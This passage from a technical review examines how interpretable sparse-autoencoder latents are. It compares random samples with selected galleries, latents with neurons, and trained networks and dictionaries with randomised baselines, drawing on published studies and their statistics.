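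The two lines of work also differ on whether units with larger effects are more interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that weights with a larger effect on the loss were more likely to be interpretable, whereas the high-impact nodes missing from Drori's circuits often looked meaningless. Both findings could be right, because the effects were measured differently. The weight study measured them over ordinary text, and a weight whose removal barely changes the loss leaves little for any test to detect. Drori measured them on narrow tasks, where a node that supports the model's general operation can rank highly without representing anything specific to the task. Scoring random channels for interpretability and measuring the effect of removing each one would help show which pattern holds in the residual stream.

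## Typical learned features compared with selected ones

Researchers have drawn far more random samples of SAE latents than of residual channels, often to compare a new type of SAE with an older one. In these samples, the typical live latent is more interpretable than the typical neuron. It is harder to tell how interpretable the typical live latent is, because the studies differ in site, pool and judge, and several report averages rather than percentages.

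| Study | Site | Random sample | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | MLP layer | 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons | one author, blind |
| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | middle residual stream | 100 latents and 100 neurons | Claude 3 Opus |
| Gated SAE ratings (2024) | MLP, attention, residual stream | 342 latents | 5 people for one model and 7 for the other, mostly blind |
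| JumpReLU SAE ratings (2024) | MLP, attention, residual stream | 405 latents | 5 people, blind |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) | attention output | 30 live latents from each of 14 SAEs | two authors |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) | residual stream | 200 live latents from each SAE | a language model |

The studies from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because the models and many of the SAEs they examined are out of date. However, these studies still provide most of the human ratings.

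### Latents against neurons

The annotator in the 2023 study gave a unit a higher score if the explanation was confident, if the activating text and the effects on the next token fitted it, and if the concept was specific. The annotator scored separate intervals of each unit's activation range to cover weak activations as well as strong ones. The median interval for latents scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even guess what it represented.

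Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 "quite interpretable", though they called this judgement very subjective. The median score for latent intervals was 12, so at least half scored above 8. The share of latents that scored above 8 could be higher or lower, because the study scored only two or three intervals per unit on average. Intervals from the same unit also share an explanation, so the 412 intervals provide less information than 412 independent ratings would. The pool excluded dead and ultra-rare latents.

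An automated test in the same study measured how well explanations predict a unit's effect on the model's output. Claude read an explanation of a unit, based on text that activates it, then had to say which tokens the unit makes more likely to come next. Half of the candidate tokens were ones the unit does make more likely and half were random, so guessing would give 50 percent. Claude averaged 74 percent for latents and 58 percent for neurons. If Claude knew some answers and guessed the rest, these scores imply that it knew 48 percent of the answers for latents and 16 percent for neurons.

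This is good evidence because the SAE's training never uses a latent's effect on the model's output. An SAE could learn latents that fire on coherent groups of text but have no sensible effect on the output. The test suggests that this usually doesn't happen, at least in a one-layer transformer.

Templeton and colleagues studied the residual stream of a much larger model. Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons, then used the explanations to predict activations on new text. The latents scored significantly higher on average. They also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the 0-to-3 rubric for how well a passage fits an explanation. The researchers also inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things.

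This comparison used neurons from MLP blocks, so it doesn't show how latents compare with the residual stream's own channels. The researchers also checked that the latents were not just copies of existing units. In a random subset from their smallest SAE, 82 percent of latents had a correlation of 0.3 or less with every neuron in the earlier layers. No latent closely followed any single residual channel.

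Early in the paper, Templeton and colleagues defer stronger claims, "such as most features being interpretable", to a later section. That section shows only that latents are more interpretable than neurons on average, which is a weaker claim. If 40 percent of latents and 10 percent of neurons were interpretable, latents would do far better than neurons, but most latents would still be uninterpretable.

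### Human ratings from several sites

The Gated SAE study, which found a small and uncertain advantage for its new design, also allows a comparison between sites. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Raters judged whether each latent had an explanation, especially for its highest activations, and answered "yes" (2), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0). A third of the 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B came from the residual stream.

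| Site | Gated minus standard SAE | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 |
| Attention output | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 |

Almost all of the overall advantage of 0.13 therefore came from MLP outputs, and the residual-stream ratings are no reason to prefer the Gated design. Ratings did not differ detectably between sites, though 114 ratings per site may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

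A follow-up study compared three types of SAE on Gemma 2 9B, including the new JumpReLU SAE, in which a latent stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. Five raters each judged whether one latent from each of 81 SAEs was mostly monosemantic, using examples from the whole range of activations. All three types received similar ratings. Of the 405 latents, 135 came from the residual stream, but the study summarised the human ratings by type of SAE and not by site.

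The same study automatically scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent from a set of passages, then predicted the latent's activations on those same passages without seeing the true values. This test is easier than one on new text, because an explanation can score well by describing only the passages it was based on. Average scores were slightly higher for JumpReLU latents than for Gated ones, and slightly higher again for TopK latents, but scores varied much more within each type than between types.

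Both studies had people rate only a handful of latents from each SAE. That works for comparing types of SAE, but it gives almost no information about any particular SAE.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* took the opposite approach, with 30 latents from each dictionary. Its two raters usually required a latent to show a clear pattern in all of its 20 top passages and in random passages with weaker activations. In GPT-2 Small, 288 of 360 latents (80 percent) passed, and the rate ranged from 60 to 97 percent across layers. In one layer of Gemma 2B, 66 percent passed.

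In GPT-2 Small, the share of latents that passed clearly declines with depth when layers are pooled. In the first five layers, 136 of 150 latents passed (91 percent), compared with 105 of 150 in the last five (70 percent), a difference of 21 points with a margin of error of about 9 points. Neighbouring layers are hard to distinguish with only 30 latents per layer.

Latents may become less coherent in later layers, or raters may find their patterns harder to recognise. The paper found that early attention heads mostly deal with single tokens and pairs of tokens, which are easy to recognise in a display. Later heads deal with more abstract patterns, which the raters warned they might miss. Both raters were authors, and they had no neurons or random directions mixed in with the latents to test how readily they saw patterns.

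### Samples from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, a language model usually does most of the rating. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has one of the better residual-stream samples because it draws from all live latents instead of a filtered group. Its SAEs each had 73,728 latents and came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Fully trained SAEs had an average automated score of 0.90 out of 1, but partly random SAEs scored almost as well.

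Zeng and colleagues' averages of 4.15 to 4.44 out of 5 are less informative about the typical latent, because they cover only latents that passed a strict filter, which used the same activation threshold for every SAE. Van der Ben and colleagues also required a minimum activation in their reliability study, but set it at 0.1 for Pythia-160M and 100 for Apertus-8B to allow for the two models' different scales.

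Studies with human judges have become small. The intruder test by Paulo and Belrose covered only 56 latents, from MLP outputs. People were right on 65 percent of trials. If they recognised the pattern on some trials and guessed on the others, they recognised it on about 56 percent. That result is less favourable than most automated averages, although it counts weak activations as much as strong ones.

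*C²R* (2026) used people mainly to check the automated judge. Three annotators repeated the test on 30 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and made 450 predictions each. They agreed with GPT-5-mini on 97.3 percent of predictions, but the correlation between human and automated scores was only 0.74. Both figures can hold if most latents have similar scores, because a few disagreements can then change the ranking. The result supports using GPT-5-mini for averages over many latents more than for deciding which individual latents are good.

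Direct comparisons between SAE features and the coordinates of the same activation vector are rare. *SAE-Audit* (2026) makes one in a system that predicts clinical trial outcomes. When the task was to predict whether a trial would be completed, 46 percent of SAE features passed a standard interpretability test, compared with 25 percent of single coordinates and 20 percent of random directions. On a harder test, 25, 7 and 4 percent passed, respectively.

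These percentages cover features used for one medical task, so they don't estimate the share for a whole dictionary. The comparison is also slightly biased against the coordinates, because *SAE-Audit* set their negative values to zero and a coordinate whose meaning lay in those values could not pass. Still, the gap on the harder test is large, and this change would account for it only if it hid many interpretable coordinates.

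### Typical latents and the model's typical concepts

Even a fair sample of latents describes only what the SAE learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much that can differ from what is in the data. The researchers built 100-dimensional artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents.

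All four types rebuilt the vectors fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. TopK did best, at 43 percent. In a version of the test where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch, recovered only three out of 3,200.

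If real SAEs behave the same way, training already selects some concepts over others before anyone draws a sample. Even if 90 percent of random latents made sense, that would reveal little about the model's rarer concepts, because many of these would have no latent of their own. The exact percentages measured with artificial features may not carry over to real SAEs, because those features pointed in random directions and occurred independently, which real concepts probably don't.

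### How easy it is to fill a gallery

Most readers see latents in papers that show perhaps 20 good examples. If a dictionary has 10,000 latents and 2 percent are excellent, the researchers have 200 excellent ones to choose from, even if the other 9,800 are all meaningless.

| Latents | Share excellent | Available to show | Expected in a random sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 1 |
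| 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.05 |

All three dictionaries could fill a gallery with 20 excellent latents, so a reader could not use such galleries to tell the dictionaries apart. A random sample of 50 latents would distinguish the second dictionary from the other two. The third dictionary's share of excellent latents is 20 times smaller than the first's, but it has five times as many excellent latents in total. Galleries can therefore improve as dictionaries grow, even if the typical latent gets worse.

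A gallery would be more informative if researchers reported how they had searched. If someone looked through 1,000 latents in random order to find 20 excellent ones, about 2 percent of latents are excellent; if they looked through only 33, about 60 percent are. But researchers usually start from a prompt that interests them or from the top of a ranked list, so we can't estimate the share of excellent latents from the number they looked at.

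A simpler solution is to publish random latents alongside the chosen ones. The web page for *Towards Monosemanticity* lets readers view the latents in random order and judge a sample for themselves. The displays for the attention-output study's 30 random latents per layer of GPT-2 Small are also online, so readers who think the raters were too generous can check the ratings.

### Selection by looks

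Latents are usually included in a gallery because someone read the passages that activate them most and liked them. The quote node in OpenAI's weight-sparse model was also chosen because it looked clear. Such examples can show that clear features exist, provided that their clarity is not a coincidence.

In a large dictionary, some latents may look interpretable by coincidence. Suppose a meaningless latent had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing 20 top passages with an obvious common theme. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about 11.7 million live latents, so even if all of them were meaningless, about 117 would pass this test. Only new tests can rule out coincidence, because the latent was chosen for its top passages, and reading them more carefully wouldn't help.

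Templeton and colleagues ran such tests on a latent that fired when a Python function contained the misspelt variable name "rihgt". It fired on similar mistakes in C and Scheme code, but not on misspellings in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code.

They then forced the latent's activation to a high value while the model was running, and the model reported an error in a program that had none. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, the model responded to a program with a bug by giving the output that the correct program would have produced.

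Another latent fired on the names of functions that perform addition, including one that did so only by calling another function. The researchers forced this latent on while the model processed a function that multiplies two numbers. The model then gave 3 instead of 2 as the result for inputs 1 and 2, and its output described the function as returning the sum.

A latent that merely looked good would be very unlikely to pass all of these tests, so the results are strong evidence for the two latents even though the researchers went looking for them. Another good reason to select latents is that tests like these need a definite hypothesis. Nobody can check whether a latent for code errors works in Scheme until someone has guessed that it detects code errors, and for many random latents there may be no guess to test. But success with two chosen latents doesn't show how many others would pass.

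### Selection by score

The top latents in a ranking by automated interpretability score are unrepresentative, because they were selected for the quality that the reader is supposed to judge. This is true even though the ranking removes personal taste and anyone can repeat it.

Polysemantic latents can also get high automated scores. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) lists the ten latents with the highest automated scores in several SAEs. For a BatchTopK SAE, the scores reached 0.887, but one of the listed latents had the explanation "legal terminology, prostaglandins, sociodemographic factors". The score measures how accurately an explanation predicts activations, and an explanation can do this very well by listing unrelated topics.

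Luck matters too, because the latents at the top of a list tend to be ones whose random errors went in their favour. If $\mu$ is the average score of all latents and $s$ is the score of one of them, its expected score on a second test is roughly

$$\mu + \text{ICC} \times (s - \mu)$$

where ICC is the intraclass correlation that van der Ben and colleagues used to measure reliability. For detection on Pythia-160M, it was 0.15 when they changed the body of text. Suppose the average is 0.67 and a latent scores 0.95. On another body of text, its expected score is only 0.67 + 0.15 × 0.28, or about 0.71.

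Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the latents on one body of text and reporting their scores on another. The scores on the second text describe the chosen latents more fairly, but they still don't describe the typical latent.

### Selection by effect

A researcher can also ignore what a latent looks like and choose it for what it does to the model's output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For the first input, they recorded how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is":

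$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

They then asked how $m$ would change if a single latent took its value from the second input while the text stayed the same. This change is the latent's indirect effect. If $m$ rises from −2 to −1.5, the effect is 0.5, which means the latent carries some of the information that the subject is plural.

Testing every latent separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how fast $m$ changes as a latent's value changes. They added up gradients at ten points between the two values. For most latents even a single gradient gave a good estimate, but in the earliest layers it often underestimated the effect.

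The researchers studied Pythia-70M, with SAEs on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. For two tasks, they took the 30 units with the largest effects. The first task was to make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", and the second was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. People rated these units and a random selection for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 100.

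| Units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Largest effect on the profession task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of an activation vector, including residual channels. The comparison in the first row is therefore closer than most to a comparison of latents with channels, although it mixes three sites.

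Random latents scored 20 points higher than random neurons, but their average of 52.8 is not impressive. The average also doesn't show what percentage of latents are interpretable, since half might be perfectly clear and half nearly meaningless, or all of them might be middling.

Selecting features by their effect made a large difference to the scores of latents but almost none to those of neurons. The latents that mattered for the profession task scored 29 points higher than random latents, a larger gap than the one between random latents and random neurons. Someone who had seen only the latents in that circuit would therefore greatly overestimate how interpretable a typical latent is.

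The 9.5-point advantage of the verb-agreement latents is less certain. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points and the random group also had 30 latents, the margin of error on a difference between groups would be about 15 points.

For each unit, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most strongly, the predictions that changed most when the researchers removed it, and a set of highlighted passages. The raters came from the Slack channel of ARENA, a community of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues call them crowdworkers, but accept that recruiting from this group affected the results and expect that ordinary raters would have disagreed more.

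The raters also tended to describe the topic of a passage, such as politics, and overlook its grammar, such as plural nouns. They could therefore give a poor rating to a clear latent for plural subjects. This may partly explain why the verb-agreement latents scored 19 points lower than those for the profession task.

Latents with large effects may score highly because latents that matter more to the model are generally easier to interpret. Or the researchers may have chosen tasks about concepts that are easy to name, such as gender and profession, so the latents that mattered for those tasks would be easy to name too. The ratings fit both explanations, but some dense latents and weight-sparse nodes have large effects and no apparent meaning, which is a reason to doubt the first.

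### When selected features are the right ones to study

A random sample would be nearly useless for some purposes. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs with 32,768 latents each, or about 620,000 altogether. Fewer than 100 units were enough to account for most of the model's performance on verb agreement. A random sample of 100 latents from the whole pool would probably contain none of the ones relevant to that task.

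The researchers also showed that selecting features by effect can be useful in practice. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it relied heavily on gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession correctly 61.9 percent of the time, but it labelled men as professors and women as nurses 87.4 percent of the time.

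A person then read through the latents with the largest effects on the classifier and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to predicting profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5 percent, and the match with gender fell to 54.0 percent, close to chance. After further training with those latents still switched off, accuracy reached 93.1 percent, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

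The interpretability of the typical latent hardly matters for this kind of editing, because the person only had to understand the latents that the classifier was using, and evidently understood them well enough. Researchers who want to edit a model this way should report ratings for the latents in the circuit, but they need ratings for a random sample of latents if they want to claim that an SAE has made a whole layer understandable.

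Selecting latents by their relevance to a task can also produce false discoveries, because among thousands of latents, some will be associated with any label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents' activations. Each knockoff has the same statistical relationship to the other latents as its original, but carries no extra information about the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff for predicting the label.

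The method made 129 discoveries with the false discovery rate set at 10 percent, so about 13 of them may be false. That rate applies to the average over many repetitions, so this set could contain more or fewer. A latent that passes the test may still contain information about the label that the rest of the model ignores, and only an intervention such as switching the latent off can rule that out.

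Selection by effect can complement random sampling but not replace it. Marks and colleagues also built an automatic system that groups similar predictions into thousands of behaviours and finds a circuit for each. Nobody picked those behaviours because they were easy to describe. Blind raters could compare latents drawn at random from these circuits with latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary, to test whether the latents that matter to a model's predictions are easier to understand.

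## Comparison with chance: random networks and random dictionaries

A fair sample shows how often a judge can explain a latent, but not how much of that success depends on what the network learned. Text is full of patterns, and annotators in the BERT experiment saw a theme even in some sets of randomly chosen sentences. For comparison, researchers run the same test on units that learned little or nothing.

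Guessing is a weak baseline for this purpose. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing scores 0.5, but latents from a random network can score far higher. What matters is how much more often learned latents pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{learned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not learned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{learned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not learned})} \times \frac{P(\text{learned})}{P(\text{not learned})}$$

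If 90 percent of learned latents and 45 percent of control latents pass, a pass doubles the odds that a latent is learned. If 87 percent of control latents pass instead, a pass raises those odds by only 3 percent.

The controls differ in what they randomise.

| Random part | Parts left intact | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights | The text and the SAE's training | A network can yield explainable latents without having learned anything |
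| The SAE's decoder directions | The trained network and a learned encoder | Explainable latents don't need learned directions |
| The SAE's encoder, which sets when latents fire | The trained network, learned thresholds and a learned decoder | Random directions can pick out text that people can describe |

### Shuffled weights in a one-layer transformer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer transformer, then trained an SAE on the randomised network.

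Many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers found no interpretation of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone provides. They based this conclusion on their own reading of the latents, but published the full set for others to check.

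An SAE trained on a random network can easily learn single-token latents. Every occurrence of "file" enters the network with the same embedding, and the random weights turn it into a vector that still differs from those for other tokens. The SAE can give that vector its own latent. The explanation "the word *file*" will then describe the latent almost perfectly, even though the network has learned nothing about files.

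### Random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 64 times as many latents as channels and 32 latents active per token. They compared five versions of each model:

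- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with every weight redrawn from a Gaussian distribution that had the same mean and variance as the original matrix
- a model redrawn in the same way except for its embedding and output matrices, which stayed as trained
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had a different vector every time it occurred

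The sample was 100 random latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and then performed the fuzzing test on marked tokens. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three random models overlapped, while the version with noise embeddings stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did relatively badly, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. The gap in small models fits the 2023 study, where automated scores separated a random one-layer transformer from a trained one.

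Random weights scored well when the input was real text, but trained weights did not in the noise version, where the input was meaningless. The high scores therefore seem to come more from structure in the text than from anything the network learned.

The scores also depended only weakly on SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only twice as many latents as channels and four latents active at a time reconstructed the stream clearly worse, yet their interpretability scores were similar. However, SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored slightly lower in the earliest layers and much lower in later ones, so the test could detect some failures.

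The paper first appeared in 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The 2026 version has the current title, which focuses on the metrics instead of the SAEs. The new title suits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs on random transformers capture everything that SAEs on trained ones do.

### Where trained and random models differed

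Heap and colleagues expected latents from random models to be simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation, in its top passages, that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that divides its activation equally among "growth", "trade", "market" and "investment" has 2 bits.

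Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. In random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower interpretability scores, so the judge did well mainly on latents that fired on one or a few tokens. Trained models also had high-entropy latents with high scores, which fired on many different tokens and still had an explanation that worked, a difference that average scores don't show.

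The paper's random sample of latents from Pythia-6.9B shows the same contrast, though it has only three latents per version of the model. Each of the nine latents from the random models fired on a single token in every passage shown, such as "papers", "small" or "Fest". Of the three from the trained model, one fired on "Security", one on phrases such as "Development Authority", and one on a mixture of code and symbols with no obvious theme.

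Some of the automatic explanations made these simple latents sound more abstract than they were. One latent fired on "Stark" in passages about the film character Tony Stark, a lighting company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Starkville. A person would notice the repeated token at once, but the explanation described nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

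Entropy is an imperfect measure of abstraction. The model with noise embeddings had consistently high entropy, so a high value can mean that a latent has no pattern. A sophisticated latent can also have low entropy. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical prose. Each would have an entropy near 0, although recognising mathematical prose takes more than recognising "the". A better measure would also account for whether the latent is inactive when the same token occurs in other contexts.

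### Random dictionaries on a trained network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE. Its experiments use residual streams from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns when to use them.
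- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- With a frozen encoder, the directions that determine when latents fire stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The interpretability scores came from 200 random latents per dictionary, excluding those that fired on fewer than one token in a million. At most about 1 percent of latents were that rare, so excluding them had little effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then used the description to judge whether each of 100 passages activated the latent, and half of them did.

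The headline result is an average of 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs. The paper also reports three other tests. Explained variance is the share of the stream's variation that the SAE reconstructs. Probing measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from one latent, and guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there. These are the results for one SAE type, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma:

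| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the causal editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both.

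Across all models and layers in the main tables, trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. Each SAE had only three training runs, so a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

The causal editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Some of the close results on causal editing therefore mean little. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE reconstructed nothing and probed at exactly chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Neither showed much ability to edit, so the small gap between them is weak evidence about whether the latents are learned.

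### How random the three baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows an angle of about 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random starting direction and $c$ is the direction of a real concept at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

This direction meets the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot about real concepts while staying "near" its starting point.

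*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the constraint makes alignment with real features essentially impossible. It calculates a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature. This rules out moving a latent's direction all the way to the feature, but not the kind of partial alignment described above.

The researchers also tried tighter limits. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Even then, a latent could have a cosine of about 0.31 with a concept. They chose the soft-frozen design because training seemed to move directions very little. In one SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions had barely changed by that point. This early measurement doesn't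 show where the directions ended up.

Fully freezing the decoder addresses the objection about partial alignment, but the encoder is still trained. Interpretability tests measure when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. A latent could learn to detect legal text and write a random direction each time, and it would pass the test because it does detect legal text. The baseline therefore shows that a latent can score well even if its decoder direction is random, which matters to anyone who wants to steer a model with that direction. Because the encoder is trained, the baseline doesn't show that random detectors are interpretable.

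The frozen encoder tests that more directly, and only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7. The trained latents averaged 0.90, and because no score can exceed 1, at least two thirds of them must have scored above 0.7. The gap between the frozen encoder and the trained latents is therefore far larger than the headline figures suggest.

Still, 30 percent is well above what guessing would produce. A judge who guessed on 100 passages would get more than 70 right less than once in 10,000 tries. In these SAEs an average latent fires on about 0.2 percent of tokens, so each latent in the frozen-encoder baseline resembles a random direction examined only near its highest values, much like those in the BERT experiment.

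The interpretability averages come from one run each. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated a similar test five times on another SAE for the same Gemma layer. The averages varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. By that standard, the gap of 0.02 to 0.03 between the trained SAE and the soft-frozen one is probably real, although the threshold may be different for a sample of 200 latents. But the gap is too small to support the claim that most of the score comes from learned directions.

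### What matching a baseline implies

People sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from these results than either paper does. The full argument would run as follows:

1. A random network or dictionary has not learned the model's features.
2. Its latents score about as well as those of a trained SAE on a trained network.
3. A high score is therefore not evidence that latents are features the model learned.
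4. Trained SAEs have therefore not found the model's features.

The claim that random networks have learned nothing is correct, but their latents can still mean something because text itself is sparse and structured. Suppose the input vector is a sum of concept directions, $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$, and a random matrix $W$ multiplies it:

$$Wx = \sum_i a_i\,(W d_i)$$

The strengths $a_i$ stay the same when the directions change, so an SAE can still find a latent that fires on the same text. Heap and colleagues make this argument for a single matrix. For networks with a ReLU, they rely on toy experiments, in which random networks preserved sparse structure and sometimes seemed to add to it. They leave open whether preserving or adding structure explains the results on language models.

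In an earlier study, SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained chess models than from random ones, which supports the view that the text matters. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the way words are. A random network would then have less structure in its input to pass on.

Whether random latents score equally well depends on the model, the baseline and the test. The claim holds best for fuzzing on large Pythia models and for soft-frozen decoders, and is weakest for frozen encoders. Where it holds, passing the test barely raises the odds that a latent reflects something learned.

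The lack of evidence does not show that SAEs fail, because a test that is too easy can give good and bad dictionaries the same score. Chanin demonstrated this with artificial data whose true features were known. A classifier using 16 latents detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy for almost every trained SAE, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Results from probing with a single latent correlated fairly well with this measure of quality, at 0.70. Chanin could not check automated interpretability this way because the artificial features have no meaning that could be put into words.

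Replies to the first version of the Pythia paper made a similar point. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply attributes to Leo Gao the view that the evaluation method is at fault and that good SAE features from random networks would be qualitatively much worse than those from real ones. Another points out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain and that random networks still have them. The entropy results in the paper's later version support this explanation. But the replies also concede that, in practice, an average score on the usual test can't distinguish random networks from real ones.

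*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also addresses the defence that SAE latents may be meaningful in groups even if single latents are not. When a classifier could use five latents instead of one, the best baseline for each SAE was still within 3 to 8 percent of the trained version. This is evidence against trained SAEs having a large advantage when latents are used in small groups, although the probing covers only a few broad concepts, such as language, profession and sentiment.

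The comparison with chance matters when a researcher uses a random sample of latents to claim that the model learned or uses the concepts in their explanations. If 80 percent of latents have explanations that predict new activations, this remains true whatever a random network scores, and someone could still use the explanations as labels for sorting text.

### Tests that go beyond explanation

Latents in trained and random networks may differ in how they affect the model's output. SAE training never uses these effects, so Bricken and colleagues argued that sensible ones must reflect the model and not just the text. In a network with random weights, we would not expect the latent for "file" to make the words that usually follow "file" more likely.

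Simple latents can pass such a test in a trained model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) removed single-token latents in six language models and found that the score for the target token fell. This held for three families of SAE, though a token that depended on one latent in one family could have backup from other latents in another. A single-token latent is therefore not necessarily an artefact, and its presence in random networks is not enough reason to discard it.

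Causal tests also need chance baselines. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a fixed threshold.

| Dictionary | Latents above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 328 |
| Random decoder | 225 |
| Trained decoder with its directions shuffled among latents | 170 |
| Random encoder | 3,040 |

The random encoder scored over nine times as high as the trained SAE because it activated nearly all of its roughly 16,000 latents, and each one wrote a meaningful direction from the trained decoder. A large count here indicates indiscriminate firing rather than a better decomposition.

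Trained encoders had a clearer advantage when the task required latents to fire on the right items. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to find corresponding items, such as terms in different languages or statements in formal mathematics. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. They decided in advance that their main claim would stand only if the trained SAE was significantly better in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It won 16 of the 17 they eventually ran and tied the other. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's ordinary activations on every task, so sparsity alone did not explain the result.

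Another way to look for learned structure is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed and check whether the same latents reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could reach high detection scores, but their latents did not reappear, whereas most of those from the trained GPT-2 did. An unstable latent can still be interpretable, so this test supplements the others.

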